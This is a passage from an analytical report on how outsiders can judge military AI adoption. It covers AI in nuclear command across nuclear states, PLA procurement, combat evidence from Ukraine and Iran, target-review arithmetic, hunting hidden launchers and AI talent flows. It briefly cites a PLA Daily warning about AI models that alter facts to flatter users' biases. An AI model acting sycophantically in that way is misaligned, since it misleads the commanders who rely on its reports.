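China shows at least two of the signs in the table, both weak. One is a possible move to launch on warning. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* cites a December 2024 Pentagon assessment that Beijing is building space and ground sensors that would give it this option. China's November 2025 white paper lists strategic early warning and rapid response among the capabilities it is developing. China also says it will never use nuclear weapons first. Launching on warning is compatible with that pledge if China's leaders would fire only after detecting an attack, but they would then depend heavily on the detection being right.

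The other sign is an active technical literature. Chinese specialists see AI as a way to screen warning data quickly and separate false alarms from real ones, giving leaders more time. Some also think it could generate options for commanders. Others warn that training data is scarce and that an enemy could deceive a model by choosing what to reveal or hide.

These articles are poor evidence of what China is building. Saalman notes that much of the literature analyses American systems, so a Chinese paper on AI in nuclear command may be about the United States. *China Brief* acknowledges that such writings are of limited use for predicting policy because Beijing is opaque about its plans. The articles are more useful for showing which problems Chinese planners might want AI to solve.

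China's chain of command could also lead observers to suspect automation where there is none. According to a study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American military research centre, nuclear orders would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, skipping the joint commands in between. A new direct line to a missile brigade could therefore simply carry orders from the country's leaders. According to the same study, joint theatre command posts would collect and analyse warning data. If that is right, there are people between the sensors and the launchers, and evidence that warnings had begun to bypass those posts would be much more worrying than another AI contract.

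### India

India's official silence about AI in its nuclear forces makes the indicators hard to interpret. A July 2022 report from its Department of Defence Production covers many military uses of AI, from robots to logistics, but does not contain the word "nuclear". Indian officials refused to discuss the subject with Saalman. The silence could mean India does little with AI in its nuclear forces, or that it keeps such work secret.

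The clearest evidence is of AI use in missile production. In February 2025, the director of India's missile laboratory said it was using AI to streamline production, including for the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles. Using AI in manufacturing, for example to detect flaws in a casing, has no bearing on who may fire the missile.

Legal arrangements for nuclear command can be mistaken for signs of automation. In a 2003 statement, India said its government had reviewed and approved alternative chains of command for retaliation "in all eventualities". A chain of command normally consists of people, and naming successors is the obvious way to prepare for the loss of the leadership. Without further evidence, the statement is no reason to suspect automated retaliation.

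### The United States

The United States is rebuilding much of its NC3, so it produces a constant supply of weak indicators. Many of the older components are analogue, and their digital replacements will be faster but more exposed to cyberattack. Hays describes the main projects:

- FORGE, a new ground system that will combine data from the next generation of missile-warning satellites;
- the Survivable Airborne Operations Center, which will replace the ageing E-4B aircraft from which leaders could direct a war;
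- upgrades to the E-6B, which relays orders to submarines as well as to land-based missiles;
- new satellite communications and ground terminals to go with them.

All of these would be necessary even if people kept every decision they make now. FORGE deserves the most attention because its output will influence whether a president believes an attack is under way. But a better warning system could also give the president more time to consult advisers.

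Strategic Command has been fairly specific about what it wants from AI. In November 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said that if a president asked for something new, he would like to return with options in a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours. He also wanted help with intelligence data and with tracking the status of his forces. He denied that the command had, or would ever have, anything like the computer in the film *WarGames*. In March 2025, he told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and needed data scientists to do so. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that his successor, Richard Correll, expects a "profound, possibly existential advantage" for the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for sensing, planning, logistics and command and control.

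TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) covers a panel where other officers discussed similar plans. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure route for an order, because no operator could judge which of many routes an enemy had compromised. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force wanted AI to predict when equipment would need maintenance.

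The officers insisted on keeping a human in the loop, but they did not all have the same person in mind. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara meant the president, who would decide whether to use the weapons. Neuman, speaking of communications, described someone who makes sure that the transmitted data are right. That is a much smaller role, because a person could perform it without having any say in whether to launch. *TWZ* summarises the officers' position as a human "in or at least on the loop", which is looser than the official policy for actions critical to the president's decision.

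In a policy statement in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress said that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a presidential order requires "positive human actions". Hays adds that the United States has made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. These policies could change, but a secret programme would contradict both the act's stated policy and repeated testimony by the responsible commanders.

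Software that changes an attack after the president has ordered it would be harder for an observer to recognise, because its contract might describe it only as a tool for adaptive planning. Long imagines a missile failing at launch and an AI system quickly working out whether another could hit the failed missile's target, and which target that would leave uncovered. He places such a system at the risky end of the spectrum if it could redesign attacks by itself, even with presidential authorisation.

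### Russia

Moscow has already built a largely automated retaliatory system, Perimeter, so the same evidence should worry an analyst more about Russia than about a country with no such history. Long links Perimeter to two features of Soviet politics, the lack of a clear succession and distrust between civilians and the military. He suggests that a leader with similar problems today might be tempted by an AI that imitates the leader's judgement and could take over if the leader were killed. It is unclear whether anyone could build a faithful imitation.

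*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, draws on sources in English, Russian and Chinese. It reports that the Russian military has been developing AI and autonomous technologies for early warning, command and communications, air and missile defence, and the unusual strike weapons that Putin announced in 2018. The defence ministry wanted systems that could carry out parts of an attack, from finding a target to hitting it, more or less independently. These included both conventional weapons and weapons that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

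Part of the reason was that the General Staff expected improving American capabilities to make Russia's retaliatory weapons more vulnerable. Russian concerns included both satellites that could track mobile missiles and drone swarms that could destroy command posts. Those fears give Russia a motive to automate retaliation, though they would also justify better warning systems or more mobile launchers.

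Russian military writers insisted that humans should stay in the loop, especially in nuclear operations. They also worried that AI systems might contain design errors or give an enemy access. McDonnell and colleagues still found it unclear how much of Perimeter works automatically.

The study is a weak guide to Russia today because its research ran from October 2021 to February 2022, before nearly all of the full-scale war in Ukraine. It shows that Russia was interested in AI for warning and command, but not what Russia has fielded since. It also does not show that Poseidon or Burevestnik, Russia's long-range nuclear vehicles, can start an attack without a human decision. Useful new evidence would include a test in which one of these vehicles changed its target without instructions, or a command missile transmitting an order that no staffed post had released.

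### Britain, France, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel

Outsiders can see the submarine bases, missile tests and mobile launchers of the five other nuclear-armed states more easily than their rules for what happens if the chain of command is cut. Britain has disclosed that a submarine captain has to read and carry out its letters of last resort, but their contents are secret. French submarines on patrol are also hard to observe. Pakistan names the body that decides on nuclear use, but this does not show what its missile units would do if they lost contact. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it publishes no nuclear doctrine. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces orders an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" could mean a launch by machine or by officers following a plan made in advance, and evidence from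 exercises would help distinguish the two.

### Is AI in charge of any nuclear weapons?

Public evidence does show AI in supporting functions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* reports that simpler forms of AI are already used in American early-warning sensors, among other areas. Long adds that the American agency responsible for satellite imagery uses machine learning for much of its initial review of new images, which are the basis for much nuclear and conventional targeting. For China and India, the evidence of purchases and production is stronger than the evidence of daily use by nuclear units.

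None of these studies describes a system in which AI has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. How reassuring that is depends on the country. In the United States, such a system would involve budgets, contractors and congressional committees that regularly release information, so there is a reasonable chance that some trace would have appeared. China and India publish much less, so an automated system there might leave no public trace. Russia has kept a partly automated system secret before, so the lack of public evidence should barely lower an analyst's estimate of the chance that it has such a system now.

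## Which indicators show how far armed forces have adopted AI?

Nobody has found a machine with the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but armed forces openly use AI for many other purposes. For conventional forces, observers therefore need to determine how far each use has progressed. For example, an army may announce a project to develop software that identifies vehicles in drone video, but soldiers may not rely on the software in battle until years later, and the project can stall at any point in between.

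### From announcement to combat

A project that goes all the way passes through roughly seven stages, and each leaves different evidence.

| Stage | Evidence | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Speeches, published plans | Announcing a goal costs almost nothing |
| Budget | Spending lines, auditors' reports | Officials may relabel old programmes as AI |
| Tender | Requests to suppliers, contract awards | Buyers may ask for things nobody can supply |
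| Prototype | Parades, trade shows, test footage | The organisers choose the conditions |
| Unit exercise | Military news, satellite images, intercepted signals | The exercise may follow a script |
| Doctrine | Manuals, training courses, new specialist posts | Units may ignore it |
| Combat | Wreckage, strike records, accounts from both sides | The weapon's AI functions may have been switched off |

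The order can vary, since troops at war often use a system before anyone writes doctrine for it.

Early evidence, such as tenders, overstates adoption because many projects fail later. An observer who counts every tender as a capability assumes that every project succeeds. If a hypothetical half of projects survived each of the four steps from tender to combat, a hundred tenders would put only about six systems into combat.

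The first stages of adoption can be far apart, as they are in the United States. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI Acceleration Strategy for the Pentagon. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reported later in the year that the budget had not followed. A former defence official told it that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use, because they need clean data, clear lines of authority and a connection to older equipment. Even a government may not know how far its own armed forces have adopted AI. In 2025, American auditors advised the Pentagon to create a way to measure progress on its joint command network, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

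Combat provides the best evidence because an enemy is trying to make the system fail, and neither side controls what the other records. But only countries at war produce this evidence. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems with their status in public data from 2019 to 2024. It classes 14 as deployed, nine as demonstrated and three as in development. All four Russian systems are classed as deployed, while none of the three Chinese systems had got past demonstration.

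Like the Altius, some deployed systems may be running with less autonomy than they are capable of. The THeMIS, an Estonian robotic ground vehicle used on the battlefield in Ukraine, can navigate by itself and may be able to select targets, but its users might not let it.

### What the Chinese military asks for

China has not fought a major war for decades, so outsiders rely heavily on its purchasing records. The newest large study is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which CSET published in February. It collects more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024.

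The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick these requests out of a larger set of procurement documents. The model then translated the requests, and the researchers read a large subset, checking the Chinese text. Their definition of "AI-related" included data storage and hardware that might support AI, so not all 9,000 requests are for AI systems. They did not count requests by military task because many were vague or covered several tasks, so the study can't show whether the PLA wants targeting software more than translation software.

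The PLA's requests cover war on land, at sea, in the air, in space and online. Most of the targeting requests are for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few are for assessing damage after a strike. One request is for a system that can control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others are for software that predicts political unrest from news and social media. None is for a major weapon. Most have small budgets and many have deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is experimenting.

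The study leaves out classified purchases, and it probably misses much of what established arms makers do, because the public requests were aimed largely at companies new to military work. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether any request produced something that worked. Their findings are hard for outsiders to check because the documents are no longer online and the researchers withheld their references. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) describes falsified bids to the PLA as common, and reports that in February 2026 the PLA banned one IT company for a year for submitting them.

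Contract awards are somewhat better evidence, because the buyer has at least found a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, published in September 2025, covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. That is about a third of the 9,000 requests, but the share of requests that led to a contract could be different. The 9,000 include early notices of intent as well as formal tenders, so a single purchase could appear more than once, and the PLA may not publish every award.

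The awards went to 1,560 organisations, of which 338 won at least two. State-owned companies and research institutes with long ties to the PLA still led, but nearly three-quarters of the repeat winners came from outside the traditional arms industry, according to CSET. Monitoring only known arms makers would therefore miss most of the repeat winners.

Tenders for commercial language models can easily be mistaken for evidence of adoption. In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported that the PLA had requested tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in dozens of procurement documents over the previous six months. Reuters, in a story carried by BusinessWorld, found a dozen such tenders but could not verify all the ones Jamestown had seen. In April 2026, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security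 Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* concluded from similar requests that the PLA was "actively adopting" these models, but the requests show only that it wanted to adopt them.

The most recent records are more specific. A November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives cites records in which the PLA sought servers to run AI models for a command system, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Seeking servers for a named purpose suggests a more advanced project than asking for a chatbot, but it does not show that a commander uses the system.

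### What Chinese military writers complain about

Chinese military writers describe problems that don't appear in purchasing records. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed barriers to military AI. The writers worried about collecting and managing military data, building advanced sensors, testing systems properly and keeping communications working in an intense war. Many doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for military use.

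Bresnick warns that the writers may not have known about the latest secret work. He also treated recommendations for future development as admissions of weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. This is reasonable, but it could make the PLA look weaker than it is, since experts in every army recommend improvements.

Later complaints in *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, concern how AI is used as well as the technology itself. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed more than 370 *PLA Daily* articles and found warnings about malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation. In June 2026, the newspaper warned about models that alter facts to suit their users' biases (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*).

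Delivery counts can overstate adoption because they include equipment that units don't use. In May 2026, *PLA Daily* said that some units did not trust their new systems and lacked the training to operate them, and that others treated new equipment as "treasured assets" and kept it locked away. The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China's rapid weapon development?* (2026) notes that the article did not name the units or say how common the problem was.

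Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, used keyword searches to track the newspaper's themes over eight and a half years. Articles mentioning AI or uncrewed systems rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. Articles saying that a human commander keeps the final decision rose slightly faster, from 45 to 153. These counts show what the PLA wants its officers to read, which may differ from what the officers do.

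Lim also argues that purges of senior officers will make some military AI less reliable. Officers who fear for their careers may exaggerate their units' readiness, and planning software that relies on their reports will then give bad advice. Software that analyses radar or satellite images would be affected much less. He has no example from a Chinese system. But disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", which shows that the leadership worries about false reports.

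The purchasing records are compatible with the complaints, because an army that struggles to combine its data has good reason to ask suppliers for software that does it. A burst of requests can therefore be a sign of weakness. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut around their lack of combat experience. On this evidence, the PLA is experimenting very widely with AI, but how much its units rely on it is unknown.

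### What the wars have shown

Ukraine and Iran provide evidence of AI use in combat, which China does not. The best-documented use is software that helps people find targets. During the liberation of Kherson in 2022, Ukraine used MetaConstellation, a program made by the American company Palantir, to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* credits this with helping Ukrainian forces make precise long-range strikes on Russian positions. This is good evidence that software supported human decisions in combat, but not that a machine chose what to attack.

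Recovered hardware can reveal more about a weapon's own abilities. Russia has widely used the Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, in Ukraine. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say it reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting. An engineer who opens a captured drone can check whether it has a camera and a processor powerful enough to recognise objects. If it has no radio receiver, nobody could have steered it after launch, though someone may have picked the target beforehand. To learn whether the drone chose its own target, the engineer would probably need its software or flight records. Without them, the question can stay disputed for years, as it has for the Kargu-2 in Libya.

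Jamming provides a rough test of autonomy. When jamming cuts the radio link, a drone that depends on a pilot will usually miss, go home or crash, while one that recognises its target can carry on. So if drones keep hitting moving vehicles under heavy jamming, they may be guiding themselves. An observer would first have to rule out fibre-optic cables, which some drones in Ukraine trail behind them and which radio jamming cannot affect. Hits on buildings are much weaker evidence, because a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without recognising anything.

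Jamming also limits the larger AI systems. The Cipher Brief reported in 2026 that most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly try to cut. In March 2026, the US Army announced Project ARIA, partly to develop AI that works when communications are poor, but the project was still at an early stage. An army's headquarters may therefore have adopted AI far more fully than its front-line units.

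The United States used AI to help plan its air campaign in the 2026 war with Iran, according to the Ukrainian-language *Chinese Military Confirms the Leading Role of Artificial Intelligence in Future Wars* (Sizov, 2026). Liu, in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, reported *PLA Daily*'s claim that the US-Israeli campaign was the first to use AI throughout the cycle of operations. But the newspaper was urging the PLA to adopt AI faster, so it had a reason to exaggerate. In their threat assessment of 18 March 2026, the American intelligence agencies wrote more cautiously that AI had influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts, which could describe anything from sorting photographs to recommending strikes.

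The number of strikes per day does not by itself show how much AI contributed, because an air force can hit hundreds of targets on the first day from a list its planners spent years preparing. A pace that stays high after that list runs out is stronger evidence, as is regularly hitting vehicles within minutes of their coming into view. However, more drones or more staff could also explain either pattern.

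A system that works well in one war also may not work well in the next. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a system tested only in temperate Europe may perform poorly in the tropics or East Asia, even if its training data included those places. Evidence from Ukraine is therefore a weak guide to how the same software would perform around Taiwan.

### When operations outrun human review

Conventional operations become too fast for human review when commanders have less time to check a target than a proper check requires. The average time available is easy to calculate:

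time per target = number of reviewers × time each spends reviewing ÷ number of targets proposed

Suppose, for illustration, that ten officers each spend six hours a day reviewing targets that software proposes, for a total of 3,600 minutes, and that a proper check takes 15 minutes, including a look at a second source and at who else is nearby.

| Targets proposed per day | Targets per reviewer | Time per target |
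|---|---|---|
| 240 | 24 | 15 minutes |
| 600 | 60 | 6 minutes |
| 3,600 | 360 | 1 minute |
| 10,800 | 1,080 | 20 seconds |

The officers can review up to 240 targets properly. If the software proposes 600, the army must either have 25 officers, leave some targets alone, or accept worse checks. The warning sign is therefore that the number of proposed targets is growing much faster than the number of staff who review them.

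A daily average can hide the periods when officers have the least time to review each target. If 200 of the 600 targets appear in the first hour, ten officers working without a break have three minutes for each. Some targets can also be struck only for a limited time. For example, a vehicle may stay in place for 20 minutes. If the software takes three minutes to find it, the order takes two to arrive and the missile flies for ten, five minutes remain for review, however many officers there are.

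The same method applies to the PLA's request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. If one person supervised 80 aircraft and each needed a decision every ten minutes, that person would have to make a decision every 7.5 seconds and would be on the loop only nominally. With 20 supervisors, each would have two and a half minutes per decision, so an observer would need to know the size of the crew as well as the number of aircraft.

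An army can have few targets per reviewer and still have poor human control, because reviewers may rush even when they have plenty of time. Israel has used an AI system called Lavender to help select targets. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* quoted an Israeli officer who said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account. If the officer was right, 60 targets would have taken him only 20 minutes, so the number of targets alone can't explain why he spent so little time on each. Orders, habit or trust in the software may have mattered more.

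Outsiders rarely know how many targets the software proposed, but they can often estimate how many the army struck. If they use the number of strikes in the formula instead, they will usually overestimate the review time per target, because the officers also spent time on targets they rejected. The result is still useful as an upper limit, because if even that is well below the time a proper check needs, the officers can't have checked properly. Interviews with former officers and leaked logs would give better numbers, though usually long after the event.

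### Finding hidden nuclear forces

AI could make a nuclear war more likely without controlling any weapon, by helping one side find the other's second-strike force. For a missile on a truck, the search has four steps:

1. Radar satellites photograph a large area, including at night and through cloud.
2. Software flags objects with the size and shape of a launcher.
3. It compares them with radio signals, drone video and past movements to rule out ordinary trucks and decoys.
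4. Sensors follow the launcher until a weapon can reach it.

AI helps most with the second and third steps, because human analysts could not examine so many images in time. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors were making it much harder for nuclear forces to hide. In their view, a moderately large group of radar satellites could almost continuously watch most of the places where a country like North Korea might put its launchers.

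False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 50,000 similar trucks. Software that spots 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the trucks would produce 90 correct alerts and 500 false ones. A second kind of sensor could remove many of the false alerts, but the launchers could move during the check. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher can be 20 kilometres away half an hour after a satellite passes.

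An attacker would also have to find nearly all the launchers, since a few survivors could destroy several cities. If it had a 90 per cent chance of finding each of 100 launchers, and the chances were independent, about ten would survive, and the chance of finding every one would be roughly one in 38,000. Against a country with only ten launchers, that chance would be 35 per cent, so small arsenals are much more exposed. The chances may not be independent, however, because a single broken code could reveal the whole force and one good type of decoy could protect it.

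Radar and light do not travel far through seawater, so submarines are harder to find and hunters mostly listen for them. Software can help separate a submarine's faint sound from the noise of ships, waves and animals, but it needs data on what the sea normally sounds like and on the water's temperature and saltiness, which bend the path of sound.

Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for software to recognise targets by sonar, describe normal ocean noise, map salinity and predict underwater temperature layers. One request was for a worldwide system that would use satellite measurements of sea height and temperature. These later requests fit CSET's 2021 prediction that the PLA would invest in AI to erode the American undersea advantage over the next five to ten years.

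These requests are weak evidence of a plan to hunt nuclear missile submarines. The same data help with weather forecasts, fishing and the safety of China's own submarines. Probasco and colleagues connect the requests mainly to a possible war over Taiwan, where China would also have to worry about American submarines that carry no nuclear missiles. Some programmes would be more worrying:

| Programme | Competing explanation | Diagnosticity |
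|---|---|---|
| General ocean mapping and sonar software | Research, safety, ordinary naval warfare | Weak |
| Many radar satellites that pass often over a rival's missile bases | Broad military surveillance | Moderate |
| Seabed sensors near the exits of a rival's missile submarine base | Watching all naval traffic there | Moderate to strong |
| Uncrewed vessels that follow missile submarines for weeks | A test against other submarines | Strong if repeated |
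| A direct link from these sensors to long-range missile units | Targeting of conventional forces | Strong if exercises practise hitting nuclear launchers |

Sceptics reply that forces in hiding have usually adapted faster than the forces hunting them. Launcher crews can use tunnels and decoys, or move when no satellite is overhead. AI also gives them new ways to hide. Researchers have made image-recognition software miss cars by putting a printed pattern on the roof. Submarine hunters also probably have few recordings of a rival's quietest submarines with which to train their software.

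The sceptics are probably right about large arsenals, especially those with submarines at sea, but their case is weaker for a country with a few launchers and no such submarines.

Even if a rival could not track a country's launchers, leaders who believed it could might disperse them, let officers fire without further orders or adopt launch on warning. Observers should therefore watch the country hiding its launchers as well as the one searching for them. A sudden increase in decoys, or a change in where launchers and submarines patrol, may show that a government no longer trusts that it can hide them.

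## What do shifts in AI talent, chips and models reveal?

An army that wants software to recognise missile launchers or plan strikes needs people who can build it, chips to run it on and, increasingly, a general AI model to start from. A country that gathers large amounts of all three gives its armed forces more to draw on, so this concentration counts as threshold (d). Outsiders can watch it fairly easily because most of the people and companies involved are civilian and publish a lot about themselves.

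Of the three, talent deserves the closest attention, because a state can buy chips or download a model quickly but needs years to train an expert. Experts also leave records, such as degrees, papers and job titles. From these, an observer can learn how many experts a country has, who is moving between countries, who is leaving civilian for military work, and whose work has suddenly disappeared from view.

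### Counting the experts

Most counts of AI talent start from NeurIPS, a large AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. For *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), the think tank MacroPolo looked up where a sample of NeurIPS authors had studied and where they worked. The share with first degrees from Chinese universities rose from 29 per cent in 2019 to 47 per cent in 2022, but the United States was still the most common place to work.

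MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives the 2022 sample as 867 authors from 186 papers, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. A rise of 18 points is too large to be chance, but a change of three or four could be. MacroPolo judged origin by the country of a researcher's first degree, so a Chinese citizen who went to university in Singapore counts as Singaporean. The conference also favours theoretical advances, so the sample may miss engineers who adapt existing software to missiles.

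MacroPolo closed in 2025. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* repeated the count in September 2026 for the 2025 conference, using AI tools to trace more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors with a Chinese first degree | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those Chinese graduates who work in China | 57% | 69% |

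The starting figures are somewhat uncertain. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), also published by Carnegie, gives 2022 shares of 42 per cent for American institutions and 28 per cent for Chinese ones. The difference may come from counting researchers by their employer's home country rather than by where they work, since MacroPolo recorded both. On those figures, the American share fell by eight points rather than twelve.

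Part of the shift may also be only apparent, because the count covers only people who publish, and American companies have become more secretive. IFP, an American think tank, notes that they used to share more. OpenAI described the design and training data of its GPT-3 model in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed research in 2022 on how performance depends on data and computing power. If American researchers stopped publishing and nothing else changed, the American share would fall even though nobody had moved.

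By a rough calculation, this could explain at most half of China's gain. Starting from the 2022 shares in the table, about 40 per cent of authors in the United States would have had to stop publishing to bring the American share down to 34 per cent. That would have raised China's share to only 33 per cent, short of its actual 41 per cent.

That cause is mostly home-grown talent. If 57 per cent of all authors have Chinese first degrees and 69 per cent of those work in China, then about 39 per cent of all authors both took their first degree in China and work there. Only about 41 per cent of all authors work in China, so nearly all of that group have Chinese first degrees. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes how China has also tried to attract foreigners over the past two years, with a new visa for scientists and lucrative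 research grants. On Carnegie's figures, these measures have barely changed who does AI research in China.

### Who moves between countries

For every researcher with an American first degree who works in China, 30 with Chinese first degrees work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio compares where people studied with where they work now, though Carnegie presents it as a balance of flows. Someone who moved to California in 2010 counts as much as someone who arrived last year. The ratio would therefore change slowly even if all movement stopped, so it is a poor early warning of changes in migration.

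Following the same people over time is a better way to measure movement. Sheehan and Zhuang took the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions, and looked up where they were in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With only 100 people, the true share who stayed could plausibly be from 79 to 92 per cent, but even 79 per cent would rule out a mass return.

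A few returnees can still matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and went home to found Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models and now makes China's best downloadable model. At least four others founded or led technology companies, or became professors at top universities. An analyst who only counted the returnees would record a loss of 10 per cent without noting that it included Moonshot's founder.

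The study also cannot show what younger researchers are doing, because everyone in it had reached the United States by 2019. Carnegie's newer figures suggest that more younger researchers never leave China. SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), from a research centre at Stanford University, counts 31 scientists in all fields returning to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. More than half of the returnees over the period came from the United States.

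### The careers of DeepSeek's authors

Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* seems to contradict the finding that Chinese researchers stay in America. It traces the careers of the 223 people who wrote the first five papers from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models surprised American observers in early 2025. About a quarter had ties to the United States, and nearly 70 per cent of those were working in China at the time of the study.

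A June 2026 follow-up for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with identifiable employers and universities, 145 had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent had ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them had returned to China.

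The two studies' findings are compatible because they sampled different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in America and checked who left, while Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written DeepSeek's papers and traced where they had been. Someone who settled in America for good would be very unlikely to write a paper for DeepSeek, so the second sample was almost bound to show a high rate of return. It cannot show that most Chinese researchers trained in America go home.

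Over half of the authors with known careers had never worked or studied outside China. Johnston and Zegart could not trace 85 of the 356, so the true share could be from 41 to 65 per cent. Even at the low end, a leading laboratory drew a large part of its staff from people who never appeared in American universities or visa records. An intelligence service that watches mainly for returnees would miss them. However, the 80 authors with some American experience were the most cited group, so the foreign connection still matters.

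### Limits on travel

China has reportedly begun to restrict foreign travel by its AI experts, but the reports rest on very few sources. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), published on 26 May, cited unnamed people who said that those doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before travelling abroad. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026) carried the same story. Reuters' *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) summarised it and added that the agency could not immediately verify it. Because all three reports repeat the same account, they count as one item of evidence.

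Bloomberg followed up in September. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that the limits had expanded to cover the spouses and children of some staff. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk, summarising Bloomberg's account, adds that the limits were not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether the same rule applied to every family.

Some public evidence supports these reports. Since 15 September, Chinese rules have allowed the authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country if they break regulations on importing or exporting technology. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns that the terms are vague and that outsiders will learn what they mean only from cases. The rules show that Beijing is worried about technology leaking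 abroad, so Bloomberg's account is probably right in outline. However, the rules do not confirm the details about AI companies.

China's travel limits are a weak sign of military work. They used to apply mainly to executives of state companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics. Extending them to private firms suggests that the government now considers commercial AI strategically important, but the government would have reason to protect DeepSeek's methods even if the company had no military customers. The limits also make other indicators harder to interpret. If fewer researchers leave China in 2027, they may be content to stay or may lack permission to go. Similarly, a well-known researcher may be absent from a conference abroad because a travel request wasn't approved.

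### From civilian to military work

A move from a company to a defence laboratory is much more informative than a move from one country to another, but the main talent studies do not track such moves. MacroPolo sorted employers into universities and private companies. A researcher who left Google to work on missile guidance at a Chinese university would look the same in its data as one who left to work on medical scans there.

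Some Chinese universities are close to the arms industry. Seven of them, including Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, are known as "the Seven Sons of National Defence". They hire AI researchers and send graduates to weapons makers, but they also teach ordinary engineering and supply civilian companies. A new professor at Beihang is therefore only a reason to look further. An observer would want to know who pays for the professor's laboratory, whether its papers have co-authors at military institutes, and whether it has applied for patents with an arms maker. A post at the National University of Defense Technology, which the PLA runs, would be stronger evidence of military work.

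A change in the flow of talent, chips or models matters more than the size of the flow. Suppose a company loses 20 researchers every year, and two of them usually go to defence institutes. If 12 go in one year, total departures stay the same, but the number entering military work rises sixfold. Only an observer who had recorded where researchers went in earlier years would notice the increase.

People can also start military work without changing jobs. Most of the companies that won repeated AI contracts from the PLA came from outside the traditional arms industry, so an engineer may move from a shopping app to a targeting program at the same company, and job records would not show the move.

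### Georgy Flyorov and the missing papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov drew the most famous conclusion from a sudden silence. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves, and announced it in an American journal. Early in 1942, Flyorov was a young air force officer serving at Voronezh, near the front. The city's university had evacuated but left its library behind, and he went there to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery.

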